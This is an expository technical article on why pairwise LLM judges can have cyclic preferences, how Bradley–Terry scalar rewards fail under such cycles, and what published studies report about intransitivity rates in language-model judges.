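# Intransitive pairwise judges and what policy optimization converges to under general preference rewards

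## Pairwise judges, scalar rewards and preference cycles

A pairwise judge is a model or a person that compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, or gives the probability that each is better. AI developers use such judges, usually language models, to train other language models. The model in training generates several responses, the judge compares them, and an update makes the winners more likely. This works best if the judge's preferences form a ranking, because there is then a best response that training can move the model towards. But a judge can prefer response A to response B, B to C, and C to A, in which case none of the three is best.

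Training needs no judge when a program can check the answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final number with an answer key. But such scripts are limited even in mathematics. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained a small model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. The model's average benchmark score rose from 13.3 to 16.3 when a rule-based checker supplied the reward, and to 31.8 when a strong language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. A short story or a piece of advice has no reference answer. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its large model Kimi K2 compare its own outputs in pairs and used the results as the reward, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025).

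*UniCreative* (2026) argues for pairwise comparison in creative writing because a score such as "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference. When two stories are compared, each serves as the reference for the other. People also recognize acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can write down what makes it acceptable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason alignment moved from explicit rules to learned evaluation.

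*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives a simple example of training with a pairwise judge. A model wrote two stories for each prompt, and a second model read both and output "A" or "B", once in each order. The trainer discarded pairs for which the judge preferred a different story in each order, and used the rest to raise the probability of the preferred story relative to the other. Such a judge is an imperfect stand-in for readers. The experiment's reference judge, trained on story pairs ranked by Reddit votes, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

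### The preference function

For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, the preference function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. For a single language-model judge, it is the probability that a sampled verdict favours $y$. When the prompt is fixed, the notation can omit $x$.

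The function is antisymmetric:

$$P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1,$$

so a response scores exactly one half against itself. A language model does not obey this rule automatically, because its verdict may depend on which response it reads first. Judging both orders repairs that. Let $q(y, y')$ be the probability that the judge picks the first response when $y$ comes first and $y'$ second. Then

$$P(y \succ y') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,q(y,y') + 1 - q(y',y)\,\big]$$

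is antisymmetric by construction. If a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second, then $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$. Averaging the two orders makes the verdicts on one pair coherent, but it places no constraint on how three pairs fit together.

A language model in training is a policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The preference function extends to policies by averaging over samples,

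$$P(y \succ \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big], \qquad P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ \pi')\big].$$

The first quantity is the win rate of $y$ against $\pi$. The second is the probability that a sample from $\pi$ beats a sample from $\pi'$, and averaging it over prompts gives a single number for comparing the two policies. Every policy has a win rate of one half against itself. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that the only model evaluation that respects both the judge's preferences and the frequency of each response is win rate against a chosen opponent, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities. The result leaves the choice of opponent open, and that choice matters a great deal when the judge is cyclic.

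### From comparisons to a scalar reward

Most preference training has gone through a single number per response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $r(y)$ to a set of comparisons and then train the policy to score highly under it. The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

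Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal the difference of their rewards. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a picture of noisy perception. The judge perceives each response's true reward plus an independent random error, drawn from a bell-like curve called the standard Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever sum is larger. On this picture there is one underlying scale of quality, and disagreement is error around it. To fit the rewards, developers minimize

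$$\sum \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\Big)$$

over a dataset in which $y^+$ is the response that won each comparison and $y^-$ the one that lost. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

The second stage trains the policy on

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over samples from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the start. For a fixed prompt the optimum has a closed form,

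$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ strongly affects how much the policy amplifies a mild preference. If A and B are the only responses and $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, the fitted reward gap is $\log(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A about 1.9 times as often as B, which matches the judge's odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A about 490 times as often. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the lead is narrow. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can become large in the policy.

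When the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge correctly, optimizing a scalar reward does not compromise the goal of maximizing win rate. Zhang and Ranganath show that, without the KL penalty, the same policy then maximizes win rate against every possible opponent, so the choice of opponent doesn't matter.

### Two ways for the verdicts not to fit

The Bradley–Terry formula constrains more than the order of the responses, as Zhang and Ranganath show with an example. If a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability 0.6 and $y_2$ to $y_3$ with probability 0.7, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Under the formula these odds multiply to 3.5, so the judge must prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ with probability 0.778.

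A real judge might put the third probability at 0.75, 0.65 or 0.55. In each case $y_1$ still beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_1$ beats $y_3$, yet no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces all three probabilities. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) sets out the definitions statisticians use to grade such cases by the size of the third probability. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of the first two, which 0.75 satisfies. Moderate transitivity requires at least the smaller of the two, which 0.65 satisfies. Weak transitivity requires at least one half, and this is the only condition 0.55 satisfies. Bradley–Terry implies strong stochastic transitivity, but the converse fails, as the 0.75 case shows.

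These failures come from how the scalar is fitted. Some scalar still ranks the responses in the judge's order, but fitting may not find it. Munos and colleagues point to a known case in which preferences are transitive but Elo scores, the chess ratings built on the same formula, get the order wrong.

If the third probability drops below one half, the preferences form a cycle, in which the judge prefers each response to the next and the last to the first, each time with probability above one half. Cycles can come from pooling the preferences of people who disagree, or from a single judge that gives weight to different qualities in different pairs. For example, suppose the judge has $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

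| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| **B** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Chaining the first two links under Bradley–Terry would give A a 74% chance against C. The judge gives it 45%. And no other scalar reward does better, even if all it has to do is give the higher number to the response that wins more than half the time:

1. A beats B and B beats C, so $r(A) > r(B) > r(C)$.
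2. C beats A, so $r(C) > r(A)$.
3. Together these give $r(A) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

The argument does not depend on the sigmoid, the amount of data or the size of the reward model, so improving any of those does not help. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, also prove the converse: if there are no exact ties and no cycles, a reward with the right order exists. They show that it is enough to check sets of three responses, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, $y_3$ beats $y_4$, and $y_4$ beats $y_1$. If $y_3$ beats $y_1$, then $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ form a cycle. If $y_1$ beats $y_3$, then $y_1$, $y_3$ and $y_4$ do. Repeating this comparison reduces any longer cycle to one of three.

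The test can also be done numerically. Reward differences around any triangle must sum to zero, since each reward enters once with a plus and once with a minus. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this sum to measure what a scalar cannot express. For a Bradley–Terry reward the differences are log-odds, and in the example they come to 0.62 + 0.41 + 0.20 = 1.23. A cycle always gives a non-zero sum, because all three terms have the same sign. But a transitive judge can also have a non-zero sum. For the one with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65, it is about 0.63.

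### No response that beats the rest

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response head to head. The example has none, because every row of the table has an entry below one half: A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B.

A set of responses can contain a preference cycle and still have a winner, meaning a response that beats every other. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. No scalar reward can order all four, but the fourth is the obvious answer to give. A cycle below the winner is therefore a problem for the reward model but perhaps not much of one for the policy. The problem for the policy begins when there is no winner. If there are no ties, this always implies a cycle. Every response is then beaten by another, so a path that keeps moving from a response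 to one that beats it never ends, and with finitely many responses it must eventually revisit one.

One can still rank the responses by how well they do on average. The Borda score of a response, after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, is its average win rate over a stated set of rivals:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the rivals come. If each response meets the other two equally often, A scores 0.55 and B and C score 0.475 each. A comes first, although C beats it.

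However, the ranking depends on $\mu$. If the rivals are A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie, then A scores 0.50, B 0.53 and C 0.49. B now comes first, although the judge has not changed. This matters in training because the rivals are often samples from a policy $\pi$. The Borda score is then the win rate $P(y \succ \pi)$, and training changes $\pi$.

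If there were a Condorcet winner, a response preferred to each of the others more than half the time, a policy that always gave it would lose to no rival. Without one, every fixed answer loses to some other. A policy that always answers A loses to C 55% of the time. If training moves it to C, it loses to B, and if it then moves to B, it loses to A. Where training leads therefore depends on the training objective as well as the preference table. A single scalar reward must either score one response highest or produce a tie. A policy trained on its win rate against its own latest samples may cycle through the three responses. Group-relative reinforcement learning credits each response by comparison with others sampled for the same prompt, so the comparison set shifts with every update. There is always a mixture of A, B and C, called the Nash policy, that no rival beats more than half the time,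 but a given training run may or may not reach it.

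## Where preference cycles come from

A judge can rank responses consistently on every criterion and still have cyclic preferences overall. Preferences can also cycle because the judge focuses on different qualities in different pairs, or because some of its verdicts are mistakes. The cause matters for training because more judge calls can correct random errors but cannot remove a cycle that is really in the judge's preferences.

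### Combining criteria or raters

Suppose a judge ranks three responses as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | A | B | C |
| **Clarity** | B | C | A |
| **Brevity** | C | A | B |

A judge that prefers whichever response wins on more criteria can have cyclic preferences. This happens, for example, when A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Condorcet described the same pattern in 1785, with three groups of voters in place of the three criteria.

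The example with probabilities 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55 can arise in the same way. Suppose 20 raters each have a consistent ranking of the three responses:

| Ranking, best first | Raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 |
| B, C, A | 3 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 |

A is ahead of B for 9 + 4 = 13 raters, or 65%. B is ahead of C for 9 + 3 = 12, or 60%. C is ahead of A for 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, or 55%. The 20 rankings could also come from one language model called 20 times, if it weighed the qualities a little differently each time.

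Pooling consistent rankings cannot produce every possible cycle, though. At most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true in a single ranking, so in any mixture of rankings their probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 1.80. A judge with probabilities of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 could not be a mixture of rankings, because those add up to 2.10.

Liu and colleagues estimated how common such cycles are by simulation. They randomly drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

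### Why a fixed weighted sum never cycles

A judge can avoid cycles by scoring each response separately and adding up the scores with fixed weights. If the best response on each criterion gets 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1, then weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for brevity give A a total of 2.2, B 2.1 and C 1.7. Other weights may produce a different order or a tie, but the totals cannot form a cycle because each response has the same total whatever its opponent.

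Many judges compare responses quality by quality instead. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied judges that prefer $y$ to $y'$ when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(y) - u_i(y')\big) > 0.$$

Here $u_i(y)$ is the score of $y$ on criterion $i$, and the increasing function $\phi_i$ determines how much a lead of a given size counts. A deficit counts against a response as much as an equal lead counts for it. If every $\phi_i$ is linear, this is a weighted sum. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, linear functions are the only continuous ones that rule out cycles among all possible responses. With two criteria, the functions may be nonlinear, but they must be identical up to a rescaling of the differences.

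The table of criteria shows how curvature can produce preference cycles. Suppose all three criteria use the same function $\phi$. In the loop from A to B to C and back to A, each response leads the next by one point on two criteria and trails it by two points on the third, so all three comparisons have the same sum, $2\phi(1) - \phi(2)$. If the sum is positive, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and if it is negative, the cycle runs the other way. Only $\phi(2) = 2\phi(1)$ avoids a cycle, and then all three responses tie.

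Counting criteria is an extreme case in which a one-point lead has the same weight as a two-point lead, so the sum is positive. The sum is negative for a judge that decides each pair on the criterion with the largest difference. Its weights in effect shift from pair to pair, so that clarity decides between A and B, brevity between B and C, and accuracy between C and A. Tversky's theorem guarantees a cycle somewhere among the possible responses, but the few that a model samples for one prompt may not contain one.

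### Ignoring small differences

A judge that uses only two criteria can produce a cycle if it ignores small differences on one of them. Suppose the judge picks the more accurate response when the accuracy scores differ by more than one point, and otherwise picks the clearer one.

| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 6 |
| **B** | 3 | 4 |
| **C** | 4 | 2 |

A judge can produce a cycle if it prefers the more accurate response but decides on clarity when accuracy scores differ by only one point. Suppose B is one point more accurate than A, and C is one point more accurate than B, but A is the clearest and C the least clear. Then A beats B and B beats C on clarity, but C beats A because it is two points more accurate. The rule is reasonable if accuracy scores are unreliable. In Tversky's example, an employer who cares most about intelligence ignores IQ differences of less than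 three points and hires the more experienced candidate.

Tversky designed gambles to test whether people choose this way. They ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the payoff falling by 25 cents at each step. Participants saw the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected participants to choose by payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles and by probability when comparing distant ones.

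Tversky selected the eight of 18 Harvard students whose preliminary choices fitted this pattern, and each then chose 20 times between every pair over five weeks. Six of the eight had cyclic majority choices, and for five the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. One participant chose each gamble over its neighbour with the lower payoff 75% to 85% of the time, yet chose the gamble with the lowest payoff over the one with the highest 85% of the time. In a second experiment, 15 students, also preselected, chose between college applicants, and about 31% of the triples of applicants were cyclic. Tversky estimated that 20% would be cyclic if preferences were transitive but variable, and 30% if people ignored small differences. None of the students had noticed the cycles in their choices, and a few asked to see the record.

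Tversky selected both the people and the options to bring out cycles, so his experiments provide little evidence of how common cycles are. Their statistics are also disputed. According to *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020), early replications agreed with him, but later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) attributes the controversy to an analysis that did not allow participants to have different true orders.

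A participant might also have had a consistent ranking on each trial, but one that changed between trials. A ranking can agree with at most four of the five links in a cycle of five gambles, so under any mixture of rankings, the probabilities of the five choices in the cycle add up to at most 4. For the participant just described, the observed proportions add up to 4.10, which is well within sampling error of 4 with 20 choices per pair.

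### Random error and position bias

A judge with a perfectly good ranking can produce a cycle by accident. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each verdict is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. A cycle forms if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or if that verdict is right and the other two are wrong:

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

A judge that independently gets 10% of pairs wrong will produce a cycle among three responses 9% of the time. Cycles are most likely when all three responses are close in quality. If the best response is far better than the worst, the judge will rarely get that pair wrong, so a cycle usually requires mistakes on both of the closer pairs.

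Even a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly will show cycles if it gives only one verdict per pair. For example, if a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability 0.60, $y_2$ to $y_3$ with probability 0.70, and $y_1$ to $y_3$ with probability 0.778, its single verdicts form a cycle 19% of the time. The next table compares this judge with the one whose probabilities are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, using the majority of repeated verdicts for each pair.

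| Verdicts per pair | Cycles from the Bradley–Terry judge | Cycles from the cyclic judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 28% |
| 5 | 9% | 34% |
| 101 | below 0.1% | 83% |

The two judges look much alike when each pair gets only one verdict. Repeating the comparisons removes the accidental cycles and makes the real one easier to see, but five repeats are too few to tell the judges apart reliably.

Position bias can produce a cycle that persists when the comparisons are repeated in the same order. Suppose responses A, B and C are close in quality, and the judge picks whichever it reads first when two responses are close. If it reads B before A, C before B and A before C, then B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. Swapping the order within each pair reverses all three verdicts, so averaging the two orders leaves three ties.

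### More responses, more cycles

Chance also plays a large part in a theorem by Liu and colleagues about what happens as the number of responses $n$ grows. They consider a panel of at least three raters, each with a strict ranking of all the responses. If the raters draw their rankings independently and every ranking is equally likely, then

$$\Pr(\text{the panel's majority preferences contain a cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

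for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. To see why, divide the responses into separate groups of three. With three raters, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the other groups. Thirty responses therefore contain a cycle with probability at least $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or about 44%. For 300 responses the figure is at least 99.7%. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely, but more slowly: with three raters its probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it.

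Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for rankings that are not equally likely. In their model, each rater builds a ranking from the top down, picking each time from the remaining responses with probability proportional to each response's weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as $n$ grows, so that no response becomes overwhelmingly better than another. With weights as far apart as 100, 10 and 1, three raters produce a cycle only about once in 14,000 draws.

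Whether cycles appear also depends on the size of the panel. Under these weights, a random rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\lambda_y/(\lambda_y + \lambda_{y'})$, where $\lambda$ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population of raters has no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a limited number of people, and if the weights differ, asking enough people about the same responses would remove them. The theorem is better evidence that limited data produce cycles than that people's underlying preferences are cyclic.

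### Noise or structure

Researchers disagree about how to interpret preference cycles in language-model judges, and a similar question arises about human raters. Halpern and colleagues note that standard reward learning treats conflicting labels as noisy observations of one shared truth, although they may reflect real differences in values.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, treats cycles mainly as noise. It assumes there is one true ranking and that each verdict agrees with it independently with probability $p > 1/2$. Under this assumption, a badly wrong verdict tends to belong to more cycles than a correct one. Suppose the judge puts the worst of ten responses above the best. Each of the eight responses in between forms a cycle of three with them if the judge ranks it correctly against both, which has probability $p^2$. A correct verdict can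 belong to a cycle only if some other verdict in that cycle is wrong. Cycles therefore help to locate errors, and the paper's filtering method is based on this.

In the simulations in *Voting with the Graph*, about 95% of groups of 8 to 12 responses contained a cycle, even with 90% of verdicts correct. But the simulations start from a true ranking, so every cycle in them must involve an error, and they cannot show that real cycles are noise. The paper acknowledges that responses may excel on different dimensions, in which case its filter could discard valid preferences.

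The prompt in the paper's main experiments could encourage such preferences. Under it, the judge must choose the more accurate response if only one has significant factual errors, and otherwise weigh five criteria. If the judge decides which errors are significant by comparing the two responses, it follows a rule close to Tversky's, and its preferences can cycle without any random error.

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace cycles to inconsistent judgments on a single objective and to the merging of several objectives into one verdict. To test this, they used 100 prompts, each with its own checklist of requirements. A language-model judge compared responses either on the whole checklist at once or on each item separately. They averaged each comparison over five queries and both response orders. Judging item by item produced fewer cycles and fewer cases without a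 Condorcet winner, but did not eliminate either.

The reduction suggests that merging objectives causes some of the cycles, but it is not conclusive, because a single item may also be easier to judge, which would reduce random error. The remaining cycles are just as hard to interpret, because five queries may not be enough to settle close pairs.

A better test would repeat every comparison many times in both orders, for each criterion separately and for the overall verdict. Averaging over the repeats should remove cycles caused by random error, and averaging over the two orders should remove those caused by position bias. If the overall verdict still cycles but each criterion gives a consistent ranking, the cause is the way the judge combines the criteria. If a single criterion still cycles, the judge may be ignoring small differences, or the criterion may combine several qualities.

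Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, come close to running the repeated-sampling half of this test. They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, repeating every comparison under four prompt wordings and in both orders. One ranking plus independent noise could not explain the results, even within a single wording and order. However, they tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which a judge can violate without having a cycle. The result is strong evidence against the simplest noise model, but it does not show how many cycles would remain under unlimited repetition.

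Chawla and colleagues propose that each model draws on several consistent rankings, like those of the 20 raters above. This can happen even when there is a right answer. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but in the rankings they fitted to one DeepSeek model, it came 3rd in two and 41st in the dominant one. They acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could produce similar data. If their explanation is right, noise and structure are not entirely separate explanations, because a judge can vary randomly from call to call and still produce a stable cycle, rather than a ranking, when more calls are averaged.

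## How often language-model judges are intransitive

Published rates of intransitivity in language-model judges range from 0% to over 90%. Much of the spread comes from what researchers count. Some count only cycles among three responses, some add conflicts that involve ties, and some count every group of responses that contains a cycle. Studies also use different sets of responses, which may come from eight different systems or from one model that answered the same prompt eight times.

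### Cycles in triples and in larger groups

The simplest measure is the share of triples (sets of three responses) that form a cycle. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Kendall and Smith introduced the count of cyclic triples as a test of a judge's reliability. They also defined a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when no triples are cyclic and 0 when the number of cyclic triples is at its maximum.

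A rate means little unless one knows what a judge would score by tossing a fair coin for every pair. Three pairs can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles, so a coin produces a cycle in 25% of triples. For a group of $n$ responses there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ equally likely sets of verdicts, of which $n!$ match a ranking. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{the group contains a cycle}) = 1 - \frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}.$$

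A given response beats all the others with probability $1/2^{n-1}$, and no two responses can both do so, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{no Condorcet winner}) = 1 - \frac{n}{2^{n-1}}.$$

| Responses in the group | Coin-flip judge: contains a cycle | Coin-flip judge: no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 69% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 94% |

The share of groups with a cycle rises steeply with group size, even if the judge is just as consistent on each triple. *Voting with the Graph* calls this share the cycle incidence rate, and Liu and colleagues fix the group size at four so that judges can be compared. Without ties, a group of four that contains a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so a cycle incidence rate of 8% means that between 2% and 4% of all triples are cyclic.

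The share of prompts with no Condorcet winner is more relevant to training than the share with a cycle. It is also lower, because some cycles involve only the weaker responses.

### Soft deviation from Bradley–Terry

A count of cycles treats a judge that prefers C to A with probability 0.51 the same as one that does so with probability 0.99. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a graded measure to go with it. For each pair in a triple, they use the judge's probabilities on the other two pairs to work out what the Bradley–Terry model would predict. They then compare the prediction $\hat P$ with the actual probability $P$ and average over the three pairs:

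$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathrm{JSD}\big(P \,\|\, \hat P\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. For the judge with $P(A \succ B) = 0.65$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.60$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.55$, the predictions are 0.35 for A over B (actual value 0.65), 0.31 for B over C (actual value 0.60) and 0.74 for A over C (actual value 0.45). The average JSD is about 0.044 with natural logarithms.

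However, a judge with no cycle can have a much higher soft deviation. Suppose it ranks the responses A, B, C and gives the higher-ranked one a 0.99 probability of winning in every pair. Because A and B beat C with the same probability, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats B with probability 0.5, but the judge gives 0.99. Its soft deviation is about 0.13, three times that of the cyclic judge. Xu and colleagues report averages of 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These values show that the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, but they are not evidence of cycles.

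### Ties

Many studies judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. Allowing ties, the three pairs among responses A, B and C can come out in 27 ways. Thirteen of these fit a ranking that allows ties, two are cycles, and the other twelve are conflicts that involve a tie. The most common conflict is that A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

This pattern is expected from a judge that cannot detect small differences, and it is consistent with a scalar reward. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge declares a tie whenever the gap is 1 or less, it will tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C. A study that counts this pattern as intransitive will report a much higher rate than one that counts only cycles.

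The coin-flip rates also change. If a judge flips a separate coin for each order, its two verdicts conflict on half the pairs. About 59% of its triples then violate transitivity in the wider sense, but only 3% are cycles, so the usual 25% baseline doesn't apply to either rate.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) report the types of intransitivity separately. They had six small models, among them GPT-5.4-mini and two versions of Google's Gemma 3, compare 200 school reading texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. Cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every model on both sets. Triples in which A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C made up at most 4.9%. Triples with two ties and one win made up 3.6% to 29.3%, and were most common for the models whose verdicts changed most often with the order of the two texts.

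Ties also explain most of the intransitivity that Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *TrustJudge*. They took sets of four or five responses to questions from two chatbot benchmarks and counted a set as intransitive if it contained a cycle or a conflict involving a tie. Llama-3.1-70B's rate fell from 15.22% to 4.40% when they broke the ties with the judge's own probabilities.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rates. On average, 68% of responses were non-transitive when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max was the judge, and 82% when the smaller Qwen2.5-7B was. With a prompt that allowed ties, the smaller model reached 91% on one set of questions. These percentages are shares of responses, not of triples or prompts. Yu and colleagues had each judge compare seven models' answers to each question in pairs, in both orders, and treated a verdict that changed with the order as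 a tie. They then looked for sets of three or more answers in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any answer to any other. They counted every answer in such a set as non-transitive, unless all the answers in it tied with each other.

A few ties can raise this measure to its maximum. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that it ties each answer with its immediate neighbours. The ties link all seven into one chain, so the rate is 100%, even though there are no cycles and a scalar reward could reproduce the order. A judge that flipped coins would also score close to 100%. The 68% therefore shows that Qwen2.5-Max often failed to separate answers of similar quality, but it doesn't measure how often the model's preferences were cyclic.

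### Close responses and position bias

Xu and colleagues measured both kinds of rate for the same judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, using published answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Both models are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the design shows what they depend on. Each judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the four probabilities. In their main results, they counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They also repeated the analysis without this band, in which case almost all the remaining intransitive cases are cycles.

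The experiment used four sets of three models, chosen so that their scores on the AlpacaEval leaderboard were far apart or close together. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the judge was intransitive.

| Gap between best and middle, middle and worst | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
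| Large, large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Small, small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's intransitivity rate of 21% to 23% includes ties. Without the tie band, its rate is about as low as GPT-4-Turbo's, so the closeness of the first figure to the coin-flip rate of 25% doesn't show that the model was guessing. On over 96% of instructions, the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one pair, so many of its averages over the two orders fell close to one half. Xu and colleagues suggest that once the order effect averages out, other fixed biases decide the comparison, such as a preference for longer answers. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, even if its judgments are poor.

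With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles became more common as the models it compared became more alike. They appeared on 2 instructions when the three models were far apart and on 23 when all three were close.

In 22 of those 23 cycles, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. The judge preferred the same answer in both orders on all three pairs for 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of those 217 had a cycle. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of cycles and that the judge's own criteria can be intransitive. For this prompt and these models, only one instruction supports that conclusion. When the judge reasoned before answering and had a checklist, only five did.

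Averaging the verdicts from the two orders, rather than using one order at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive cases, counting those that involve ties, by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest for the three close models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of intransitive cases because it turned confident verdicts that depended on the order into ties.

Changing the prompt did not reduce the number of cycles among the close models. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned before giving its verdict, the order of the two answers mattered less, but the number of cycles rose from 23 to 47. Adding a checklist to the original prompt left the number at 23.

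### Cycles between models

Cycles on single prompts may disappear when preferences are averaged over many prompts. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. When they used only one call per pair, in a random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

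Even without cycles, the average win rates did not quite fit the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Deviations of this size were enough to change the order of a leaderboard that ranks models by win rate against one fixed opponent. Only 20% of the 20 models kept the same position regardless of which one served as the opponent.

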